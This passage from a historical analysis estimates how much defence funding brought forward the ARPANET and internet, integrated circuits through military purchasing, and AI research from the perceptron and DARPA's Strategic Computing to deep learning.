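Without defence funding, packet-switched networks would probably still have appeared soon. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a civilian government laboratory, worked out packet switching in the mid-1960s without knowing about Baran. Roberts heard about both men's work at a conference in 1967. The ARPANET took the word "packet" from Davies's group, and around the same time Roberts raised the planned speed of its lines from 2,400 to 50,000 bits a second. Leiner and colleagues name a third inventor, their co-author Leonard Kleinrock, but Davies disputed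 that claim. Even without Kleinrock, two independent inventors in five years suggest that the idea was within reach of anyone who had to connect computers. The equipment was also getting cheaper, and by 1971 Bolt Beranek and Newman had a compatible IMP that cost half as much as the original.

DARPA was well ahead in funding packet switching. Davies lacked the money for a national network, and the British Post Office did not open an experimental packet service until 1976. The French telephone authority planned to open its public network, Transpac, in 1978. By then these organisations could learn from the ARPANET, so their networks might have come later without it. But the British government might have backed Davies sooner if it had not been able to watch an American trial.

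Tymnet is the best evidence for a purely commercial route. Tymshare, an American company that sold time on its computers, built the network so that distant customers could use them. Bolt Beranek and Newman state that Tymnet developed in parallel with the ARPANET and at first used substantially different technology. Other sellers of computer time would have had the same reason to build a network.

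AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, is the usual example of a private company that missed the chance. Baran recalled that its engineers dismissed his design in the 1960s, and Roberts recalled that it declined to take over the ARPANET in the early 1970s. Both accounts come from men whose ideas AT&T had turned down. Bolt Beranek and Newman found AT&T helpful as a supplier of lines, and by the time the firm wrote its history, AT&T had announced its own public packet service. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly with little reason to undercut its telephone business, so its refusals are weak evidence about what companies in a competitive market would have done.

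### Would an open internetwork have come anyway?

This is much less certain. An open internetwork joins networks regardless of their design or owner, and lets anyone with a connection offer a new service. In the 1970s and 1980s, the telephone companies and computer makers were building other kinds of network.

Under the telephone companies' X.25 standard, the carrier sets up a connection between two computers, called a virtual circuit, and takes responsibility for delivering the data in order. A companion standard, X.75, joined one carrier's network to another's. Carriers in several countries agreed on both with what Bolt Beranek and Newman called "remarkable speed". An international data network was therefore already developing without TCP/IP, but the carriers would have controlled it and decided what to charge for.

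In the early 1980s France's telephone authority began giving households free Minitel terminals, which reached online services through Transpac. Within a few years millions of people were using them to look up telephone numbers, buy train tickets and chat, well before most Americans had heard of the internet. Outside firms could offer services, but the authority ran the network and handled the billing. Minitel weakens the claim that the public would have waited decades for online services without DARPA. It also suggests that those services might have stayed national and under a single operator's control, since Minitel never spread far beyond France.

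France also had a more open design. In the early 1970s Louis Pouzin led CYCLADES at a civilian state research institute, and made the computers at each end responsible for reliable delivery. Kahn and Cerf drew on this work. CIGALE, the part of CYCLADES that carried the packets, also strongly influenced a joint European research network. But the French government cut CYCLADES's funding in the late 1970s, when the telephone authority was backing Transpac. An international group of network researchers also agreed on an open protocol, but finished it just as the carriers submitted X.25 for approval. So other people had the main idea but lacked a sponsor who would keep paying and a large group of users who would adopt it.

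The computer makers IBM, Digital Equipment and Xerox each had their own networking system, and many sellers treated TCP/IP as a nuisance to add on to theirs. Baran and colleagues had warned in 1974 that private networks might be "nervous about interconnecting", because Company A could not promise good service to customers who also depended on Company B. They proposed that the military transfer parts of the ARPANET to an industry consortium, which would set standards and settle payments between networks, but the Pentagon kept the network.

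DARPA did not face the same difficulty, because it paid both the people who ran the network and most of its first users. It could therefore insist that they cooperate, whereas a company would have had to persuade its competitors to do so.

### How many years did DARPA save?

The answer depends on which arrival counts.

| What arrived | Actual date | Plausible date without DARPA | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
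| A packet network linking distant sites | 1969 | 1972–1977 | 3–8 years |
| An open network of networks in regular use | 1983 | 1988–1998 | 5–15 years |
| Online services on an open network for the general public | about 1995 | 1995–2005 | 0–10 years |

The dates for the open internetwork are closer to guesswork than those for packet networks, which are based on Tymnet, Davies and the British and French public services. Suppose that researchers in the CYCLADES tradition would have succeeded by 1988 with probability p, and that otherwise frustration with incompatible networks would have produced something similar by 1998. The expected acceleration is then 5p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 10p years, which is ten years if p is 50% and seven if p is 80%.

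The public gained less, because people at home also needed cheap computers, modems and something worth connecting for. The last of these was the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented around 1990 at CERN, a civilian physics laboratory in Geneva. The web could still have appeared on time if an open internetwork had come in 1988, but a delay until 1998 would have made the public wait much longer, unless something like Minitel had filled the gap.

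None of these ranges has strong evidence behind it. Every major network after 1972 could draw on the ARPANET, so no country shows what would have happened without it. The people who built the ARPANET also wrote much of its history. Even so, the evidence fits Ruttan's "substantially delayed" better than Mazzucato's claim that the revolution would never have occurred.

### What DARPA did and what others did

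DARPA paid for a large network trial before there was a clear market. Its contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, thought the conditions mattered as much as the money. The company listed several reasons for the network's success: the work was unclassified, the network was free to its users at first, it needed no elaborate access controls, and it did not have to connect to older systems. Hauben, in *Behind the Net*, also calls DARPA's way of managing its contractors crucial.

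Budget size explains much less. SAGE, the US Air Force's computerised air-defence system, cost $8 billion by Press's figures, over a hundred times Cerf's guess at the ARPANET's cost. It trained thousands of programmers but did not lead to an open network.

The Pentagon also helped as a customer by requiring TCP/IP in many of its purchases. By the early 1980s, dozens of companies were adding the protocols to their products because they saw demand. DARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to put TCP/IP into its version of Unix, an operating system that many computer scientists used daily. Defence support for the internet was therefore mostly open research funding, with procurement and some central direction added later.

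Opening the network to everyone took civilian money as well as military money. DARPA's rules kept many interested groups off the ARPANET, and after the 1975 handover the Pentagon limited it to government business. The NSF, by contrast, paid for a university's connection only if the university offered it to all qualified users. NSFNET's backbone grew from six sites to 21, and by 1995 the internet connected more than 50,000 networks. The NSF spent roughly three times as much on NSFNET as Cerf thinks DARPA spent on the ARPANET, though inflation had reduced the dollar's value by then.

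Free publication helped both agencies' work spread. From 1969 the engineers circulated their proposals as Requests for Comments, which became the internet's technical standards. Any student or start-up could read them and build a compatible product without asking permission. The ARPANET's software was in the public domain, so companies could get that too. Telenet, one of the first commercial packet carriers, built its service directly on ARPANET technology and made Roberts its president.

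Some of this could apply to AI, but it gives little support to the union that Karp and Zamiska propose. Exclusive control of battlefield AI would require secrecy, and the ARPANET's builders credited their success partly to working without it. DARPA also had little private competition in 1969, unlike any government AI programme today. A closer parallel would be public funding for work that AI companies underfund because it would also benefit their competitors, such as shared methods for testing models or common standards for how AI agents interact. A civilian agency could pay for most of that, as the NSF did for the internet.

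## Integrated circuits and military purchasing

An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines transistors and other electronic parts in one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959, largely with their own money. The US government then bought nearly all the output until 1964. It mattered mostly as a customer, paying prices that hardly anyone else would accept, whereas with the ARPANET, DARPA paid for the development itself.

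### Who paid for the invention

The armed forces badly wanted better electronics in the 1950s. According to a study cited in *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), faulty vacuum tubes were keeping 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly in 1952. Transistors were more reliable, but designers used so many of them, with so many connections, that equipment kept failing.

Each service funded its own solution. The Navy spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, a method of assembling stacked components by machine. It worked, but new ways of making transistors had overtaken it by 1953. The Army spent $26 million on a similar scheme, the Micro-Module. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", in which a single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit, with nothing in it that corresponded to the usual components.

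None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one by hand, without government funding, and demonstrated it in September 1958. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild saw how to manufacture integrated circuits with the company's planar process, which builds the parts into a flat silicon surface. A 1977 study from MIT, quoted by Slomovic, concluded that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defence projects.

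*Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command booklet (c. 1965), credits the technology's "birth and explosive growth" to Pentagon policy, Air Force management and industry's response. It counts the integrated circuit as the first useful result of molecular electronics. But the Air Force gave Texas Instruments its $1.15 million development contract only after Kilby's demonstration.

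The booklet's claim about demand is better supported. Slomovic writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when Kilby did the work. David Mowery, in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*, compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize. So the Pentagon probably encouraged the invention without paying for it. This encouragement may not have sped up the invention by much, since Kilby and Noyce arrived at it within months of each other, and Geoffrey Dummer, at a British government radar laboratory, had described the idea in 1952.

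### How the orders lowered the price

The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. IBM, the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, chose not to use them in its System/360 computers. But missile and spacecraft designers cared more about weight, power consumption and reliability. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. These two decisions moved the technology into large-scale production.

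The Apollo computer used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each (Computer History Museum, *1962*), for a total of $4–6 million. Purchases for Minuteman II were much larger, at $16 million in 1965 alone, or about a fifth of all integrated-circuit sales that year, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). NASA is a civilian agency, so some of the credit belongs outside defence, but most of the government's money came from the military.

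Guaranteed orders made it worthwhile for firms to build production lines, and government payments during the work further reduced their risk. As output rose, engineers learned to produce fewer defective circuits. A factory makes many circuits on one silicon wafer, and at first most of them don't work. Slomovic gives typical figures from the 1970s: about 9% of circuits survived every stage of production for a new product, and 26% for a mature one. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, that improvement alone cuts the cost of a working circuit by about two-thirds.

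The military also made firms share what they learned. It did not want a missile to depend on one factory, so it required suppliers to give another American company, known as a "second source", the designs and manufacturing knowledge it needed to make an identical chip. Newer firms benefited from military purchasing in particular. In 1959 they received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales, according to figures Mowery takes from the economist John Tilton.

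Commercial buyers entered the market as prices fell. By May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) was asking whether a price war had begun. Fairchild was selling cheaper industrial chips that matched its military ones except in the temperature range they could withstand.

Military volume does not explain every price cut, though. EEJournal recounts that the Apollo team ordered 64 circuits from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each early in 1962, while Fairchild was charging $29.10 in April. Fairchild could deliver from stock because it used the planar process, while Texas Instruments was still making its circuits by hand. That difference existed before either of the two big programmes had bought chips in quantity.

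### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how cost falls as a industry gains experience. Tilton estimated that each doubling of cumulative output lowered the cost of early semiconductors by 20–30%. Taking the middle of that range, and assuming that prices follow costs,

price = 20 × 0.75^(log₂ N) dollars,

where N is the number of integrated circuits made so far, in millions. The formula starts from 1963, when the average price was about $20 according to Electronics World. Sales up to then came to $20 million, or roughly one million circuits.

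Sales in 1964 were $41 million. At about $10 each, that is four million circuits, which brings the cumulative total to five million. Going from one million to five million takes 2.3 doublings, and $20 × 0.75^2.3 is about $10, which matches the assumed price. The table repeats this calculation for each year. The sales figures are Tilton's, as Slomovic reports them, and Tilton estimated the government's share for the first three years. The 1962 price is Fairchild's, and the prices from 1964 onwards come from the formula.

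| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Approximate price | Circuits made so far (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $29 | 0.1 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $20 | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $10 | 5 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $6.00 | 18 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $3.70 | 58 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $2.50 | 149 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $1.80 | 321 |

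The result is sensitive to the learning rate. At 20% per doubling, the 1968 price would be about $3.90, and at 30%, about 60 cents. The middle path fits Electronics World's forecast of $1 by 1970 reasonably well. But a learning curve can exaggerate the effect of orders, because some improvements, such as larger wafers, might have come with time however many chips were bought.

### How many years did the orders save?

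If the government had bought no integrated circuits and private customers had still bought as many each year as they did, total sales by the end of 1965 would have been about 4.3 million, slightly below the actual total at the end of 1964. On this assumption, the government's orders saved about one year.

That is close to a minimum, because private customers bought almost no circuits at 1963 prices and bought them in large numbers only after government orders had made them cheap. Without those orders, someone else would have had to pay for the early, expensive production.

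Buying integrated circuits before prices fell cost surprisingly little extra. Buyers spent $61 million on the first five million circuits, which would have cost about $30 million at 1965 prices. The extra $31 million was about 5% of the semiconductor industry's sales in 1963. Private firms could have afforded it by selling below cost for a few years. But each firm had a reason to let another go first, because engineers moved between companies and semiconductor patents were widely licensed, so competitors would have shared the benefit.

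Computer makers would probably have solved this problem before long. The number of parts in their machines was growing quickly, and they had the same trouble with failing connections as the military. IBM's next major family of computers, announced in 1970, used integrated circuits. The acceleration was therefore plausibly one to five years, and three is a reasonable guess. Slomovic similarly concludes that government intervention might at best have produced the industry "a few years earlier".

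The early purchases also influenced who led the industry. Dummer had the idea first, in Britain, but British firms had no customer on the scale of the Minuteman programme. Britain was cutting back its missile programmes just as the American ones grew, and European defence ministries mostly bought from established suppliers.

### When the Pentagon was no longer the main customer

By 1979 the military and space programmes bought only about 10% of the semiconductors sold by American companies, down from half in 1960. Chipmakers designed for computers and consumer goods, and military chips fell behind. The Pentagon responded in 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme. It planned to spend about $200 million over six years, but the programme ran until 1990 and cost nearly $900 million. The Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) wrote that VHSIC used virtually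 all of the department's silicon research money in that decade.

Norman Augustine, chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the programme one of the department's two or three most important technology programmes in his introduction to the board's *Final Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits*.

Mowery judges that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing in 1988, reports that contractors met the first target, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of 1979, but that hardly any of the chips were being used in weapons. Only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting new circuit cards that used them. Managers of weapons programmes didn't want to risk their budgets on expensive, untried parts, although the managers of Minuteman II had taken that risk.

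The Pentagon made matters worse by restricting commercial use of VHSIC technology, because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy it. Contractors objected, having put in about $300 million of their own money in the hope of selling to the much larger civilian market. Intel refused to take part, and by 1988 it was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. AT&T had worried about similar restrictions forty years earlier. Its Bell Laboratories had paid for the transistor research itself, so it was able to wait until a week before the public announcement to tell the military.

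VHSIC probably did little to speed up chip development. General Electric did not win a contract for the main phase, but it funded its own version from 1982 and was only about a year behind the contractors. VHSIC may deserve some credit for that programme too, if General Electric started it to compete with them. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) finds no major technical advances from VHSIC but credits it with pushing American chipmakers towards longer-term research.

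DARPA had more success with a programme for very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with many thousands of transistors. It paid universities to develop new designs and design tools. From 1981 its MOSIS service combined designs from many groups on shared wafers, so a student could have a chip made without paying for a whole production run. DARPA (2018) credits the programme with faster graphics hardware, a field that later produced the gaming chips used for neural networks, and with reduced instruction set computing (RISC), which speeds up a processor by leaving out rarely used instructions. DARPA is judging its own work, and IBM had built an early RISC machine with private money. Still, the agency let many more people try out a design, which VHSIC's large contracts with established firms could not do.

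### SEMATECH

In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. In 1987, 14 American firms with more than 80% of the country's chipmaking capacity formed SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year and the members at least as much. Supporters of the defence funding argued that American weapons depended on a healthy civilian chip industry, which military orders could no longer sustain.

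SEMATECH aimed to raise yields, make smaller features on chips and improve production equipment. Its members were supposed to share their manufacturing methods, but they competed in many of the same markets and were unwilling to do so. The consortium turned instead to helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers, agree on technical standards and plan about five years ahead. This worked better, although some important American equipment makers still went out of business.

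American firms had begun to regain market share by the early 1990s, but Mowery calls SEMATECH's contribution controversial. Japanese manufacturers were declining for other reasons, and new South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers were buying American equipment.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in the 1990s that membership in the consortium led firms to spend less on research overall. This could be a benefit of sharing results, since firms need not repeat each other's experiments. But it also suggests that public money partly replaced private spending, and that members would have paid for the useful parts themselves. Federal funding had ended by 1997, and leading chipmakers kept the consortium going.

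### A customer who pays more than anyone else

Military purchasing worked in the 1960s because the Pentagon and NASA would pay far more than anyone else for an immature product, and because they wanted much the same product that civilian customers would want once it was cheap. Neither condition held by the time of the VHSIC programme, and spending four times the planned budget did not make up for that.

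Consumers and firms already buy AI in volume, so its developers do not need Pentagon orders to get started. If AI costs followed the same learning curve, government purchases that added 5% to cumulative output would lower costs by only about 2%. Government purchases could matter more for products that private customers do not yet value enough to buy, such as AI hardware with strong protection against tampering.

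## DARPA and artificial intelligence before 2020

From the 1960s to the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI research, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The agency rates its own contribution highly, and in *A Protean Technology*, an article for DARPA's sixtieth anniversary, Everett says it has been at the forefront of the field since 1963. But for most of that time DARPA mainly backed symbolic AI, programs that reason with hand-written rules. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn from examples, and much of their funding came from elsewhere.

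### The Navy's learning machine

The US Navy funded a neural network several years before DARPA took up AI. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the Office of Naval Research. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* by Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960) describes a working version, which the laboratory built under a Navy contract. The machine detected simple shapes with a grid of 400 light sensors and learned to tell them apart.

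A perceptron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ. If the answer is wrong, it changes each weight:

new w = old w + η × (right answer − given answer) × x,

where the answers are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and η sets the size of the step. Nobody has to write a rule for what a square looks like.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such machines could not learn. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ should answer yes only when exactly one input is on. Answering yes to each input alone requires w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Answering no when both are off requires θ ≥ 0, and answering no when both are on requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But the first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative, so no choice of weights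 works. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train such a network.

IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) gives the usual account, in which Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) cut off funding for neural networks and started the first "AI winter". Rosenblatt's death in 1971 set the field back further. Minsky had a stake in the dispute, since his laboratory was one of the main recipients of DARPA's money for symbolic AI.

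### Grants without conditions

AI began with private support. In 1956 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM lent researchers. But IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 advised against broad support for AI. Private companies were not going to fund the field on a large scale at that point.

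DARPA began funding AI research in 1963. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, and Stanford and Carnegie Mellon became the other main centres. DARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Its grants had few conditions. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that once the money arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with" (quoted in Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and later withdrew its funding, so they had little reason to flatter the agency.

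This money trained a generation of researchers and helped build three of the best computer science departments in the country. It also paid for work that outlasted the early programs, such as the planning system for Shakey, a mobile robot at SRI. But the forecasts of the field's founders were far off. In 1960 Herbert Simon, Newell's collaborator, expected machines to be capable of doing every job in organisations in much less than 25 years.

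### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, recalled that the office began to stress possible uses rather than theory in its budget requests for AI.

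George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975, asked of every proposal what was new in it and how he would know it was making progress. When some AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions, he called that irresponsible. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to cut support for AI, and it may have encouraged American sceptics.

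DARPA's cuts to AI funding were smaller than is commonly believed. The National Research Council found that the agency's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although robotics at SRI suffered. An article in Communications of the ACM disputes that there was an AI winter at all, because membership of the main American AI society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. But that figure covers the whole field, so work on neural networks could have declined while symbolic AI grew.

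### Teaching computers to recognise speech

In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought the goal was impossible. Roberts wanted a machine that could understand anyone using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers settled on 1,000 words, spoken by a few people in a quiet room on a restricted subject. DARPA spent $3 million a year on the programme for five years.

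Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest. By 1976 it could understand about 95% of test sentences drawn from a 1,011-word vocabulary. But nobody had agreed at the start how to run the tests. DARPA's managers disputed the result and cancelled the planned second phase.

The more important product came from James and Janet Baker, two graduate students who had moved to Carnegie Mellon to work on speech. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers a knowledge of grammar and of the speaker's intentions. The Bakers relied on statistics instead. Their program looked for the words that maximised

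P(sound | words) × P(words),

which is how likely those words are to produce the recorded sound, times how likely anyone is to say them. The method uses hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had developed much of the theory.

The Bakers took their work to IBM in 1975, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, and in 1997 released a program that could take dictation at normal speed. IBM was selling a competing product within weeks. IBM had funded its own speech research since the 1970s, so DARPA probably brought usable dictation forward by only a few years. But DARPA had invested in the work when a leading expert at the richest private laboratory in the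 field considered it hopeless.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

By the early 1980s DARPA's managers thought AI was ready for military use. Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols and now ran the computing office, proposed a programme structured as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would allow faster computers, the computers would run better AI software, and the software would produce machine intelligence at the top. War on the Rocks describes computing power as the main limit on AI at the time.

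Kahn wanted to build up the technology and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for such a vague plan, so he added three military applications with target dates: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a planning system for the Navy. Japan had just announced a national programme to build intelligent computers, which alarmed Congress and helped Cooper get the money. The Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost almost exactly $1 billion, of which about 60% went to industry.

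The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled box about three metres high, built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta near Denver. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but suitable computers in 1983 could run only 30 to 40 million. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road at about 3.5 kilometres an hour.

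The vehicle then had trouble with shadows, mud on the tarmac and the glint of polished pebbles under a low autumn sun. The engineers found that no single program could follow every kind of road. By November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins. But the Army had never asked for a driverless vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) nevertheless calls it the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving.

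**The Pilot's Associate** combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They were meant to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action in a simulator, but it took 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute flight. This was within the plan, because everyone expected faster computers. The system never reached a working cockpit, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, but some of its parts and lessons went into later projects.

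Battle Management did best, giving the Navy two useful expert systems for planning and analysis. The developers worked near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed their programs the same data that reached the commanders. Naval officers tested each version and told the developers what to change.

### Why machine intelligence did not arrive

Strategic Computing needed all four layers of its pyramid (chips, computers, AI software and applications) to succeed, whereas the Manhattan Project had needed only one of its five methods to work. If, for illustration, each layer had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all four would succeed would be only 24% (0.7⁴).

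AI software was the weakest layer. DARPA had hoped for a general expert system that engineers could adapt to any subject, but only programs written for one narrow task worked well. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought that the field lacked the basic ideas it needed and that neither more money nor harder work could supply them.

The timetable made things worse because DARPA started the applications before the research they were supposed to use. Martin Marietta had to demonstrate its vehicle in May 1985, but some of the university teams meant to supply its vision software did not have contracts until that August or later. The company therefore bought what was already on the market. Further demonstrations then left it little time to try anything risky. Kahn and Cooper had both left by the end of 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose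 a management plan on the programme.

The hardware was more successful. DARPA supported massively parallel computers, which split a calculation among thousands of processors. The best known, the Connection Machine, had about 65,000. These computers were hard to program and of little use for symbolic AI, most of which needed its steps done one after another. DARPA gradually dropped machine intelligence as the goal and pursued a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. It had been right about parallel computing, which suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic consists of many small multiplications that can run at the same time.

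### Japan's civilian version

Japan's civilian Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a similar investment in its Fifth Generation project, which it launched in 1982. It spent more than 50 billion yen (around $400 million) over about ten years. Engineers on loan from the big Japanese electronics firms worked together at a new institute in Tokyo. They aimed to build parallel computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts, translate between languages and converse with their users.

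Researchers in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme built the parallel computers and published the software, but few customers wanted either. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that specialised machines soon lost their advantage. The same rapid improvement ruined the American firms that made computers for symbolic AI. According to Roland and Shiman, the American lead over Japan in AI grew during these years, though they give the programme only part of the credit.

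Military control was probably not the main reason for DARPA's failure, since the civilian project failed in much the same way. Both governments had accepted the leading experts' view that intelligence was mostly logic and stored knowledge.

### A logistics planner, driverless cars and Siri

Strategic Computing produced one celebrated military success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped American planners schedule the movement of troops and equipment to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART repaid the agency's entire investment in AI. The National Research Council took this claim from a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which paraphrased the director. Roland and Shiman repeat a version in which DART repaid only the AI spending within Strategic Computing. Neither version includes a calculation,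 and the association represented people who depended on such funding. DART was clearly useful, but the repayment claim is little more than an anecdote.

In 2004 DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with the first Grand Challenge, a race that offered $1 million to the winner instead of paying a contractor in advance.

| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 vehicles started and none finished; the best covered 7.4 miles |
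| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 started and five finished; Stanford won in just under seven hours |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets with traffic | 11 started and six finished; Carnegie Mellon won |

The vehicles improved greatly between 2004 and 2005, and DARPA spent much less than it would have on a conventional programme because universities and sponsors paid for most of them. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams to start its own project, which became Waymo. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

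Work on self-driving cars began before DARPA's races. In 1995 a car built by Ernst Dickmanns's group at the German armed forces' university in Munich drove to Denmark and back, mostly by itself, after years of funding from carmakers and European governments. Carmakers might have returned to the problem without the races once sensors and computers became cheap. It seems reasonable to estimate that the races sped up self-driving cars by three to five years, mostly by bringing the right people together and convincing Google that the problem could be solved.

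Siri also began as a DARPA-funded project. From 2003 the agency paid SRI and more than twenty other institutions about $150 million to develop an office assistant that would learn its user's habits. SRI set up a company in 2007 to sell a simpler assistant for phones. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the next year. Google had offered voice search on phones since 2008 and released its own assistant in 2012, so DARPA's funding probably brought voice assistants to the public only a year or two sooner.

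### Who paid for deep learning

Modern AI is based on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its main papers usually list the researchers' funders or employers, so their funding is fairly easy to trace.

| Step | Year | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, a way to train several layers | 1986 | Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation |
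| Convolutional networks that read handwriting | 1989 | AT&T's Bell Laboratories |
| A practical way to train deeper networks | 2006 | Canadian public funds and a British charity |
| Victory in the ImageNet picture-recognition contest | 2012 | University of Toronto, mainly on Canadian public funds |
| Attention, which lets a network pick out relevant words | 2014 | Canadian public funds |
| The transformer, the design behind most language models | 2017 | Google |

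Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error, working back from the output layer by layer. It solved the problem that had stopped the perceptron. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in *Nature* in 1986, and thanked the Navy's research office for its support. Their other funder was a private foundation, but its wealth came from the sale of a company that had grown out of RAND, the Air Force's research organisation. Defence money therefore deserves real credit, but without the Navy the method would probably have been delayed only briefly. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had published the underlying mathematics in 1970, Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and Yann LeCun in Paris had reached a similar method in 1985.

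DARPA played a smaller part in neural-network research. Strategic Computing had largely dismissed neural networks, but Schwartz began to fund them in the late 1980s. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a neural network to steer the university's experimental van, partly with money from the Navy and Strategic Computing. Around 2010 DARPA started its Deep Learning programme, which supported Andrew Ng's group at Stanford and LeCun's at New York University. By then the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is mostly publicly funded, had been supporting a network of deep-learning researchers under Hinton for about six years.

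Some of this work may even have moved abroad because of defence funding. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, and has said he did so partly because he was reluctant to take military money, which then funded most American AI research.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. They had trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Together the cards could perform at most about 3.2 trillion operations a second, so the training took up to

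3.2 × 10¹² operations a second × 475,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A computer performing a trillion operations a second, DARPA's old target, could have done this in about 17 days. Intel built one for the US nuclear weapons laboratories in 1996, using a design descended from work that Strategic Computing had funded. It cost around $50 million, while the two graphics cards cost about $1,000. No university would have got such a machine for an experiment that most experts expected to fail. DARPA's earlier chip-design programme had contributed to graphics hardware, but gamers paid for most of the fall in price.

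### What the money changed

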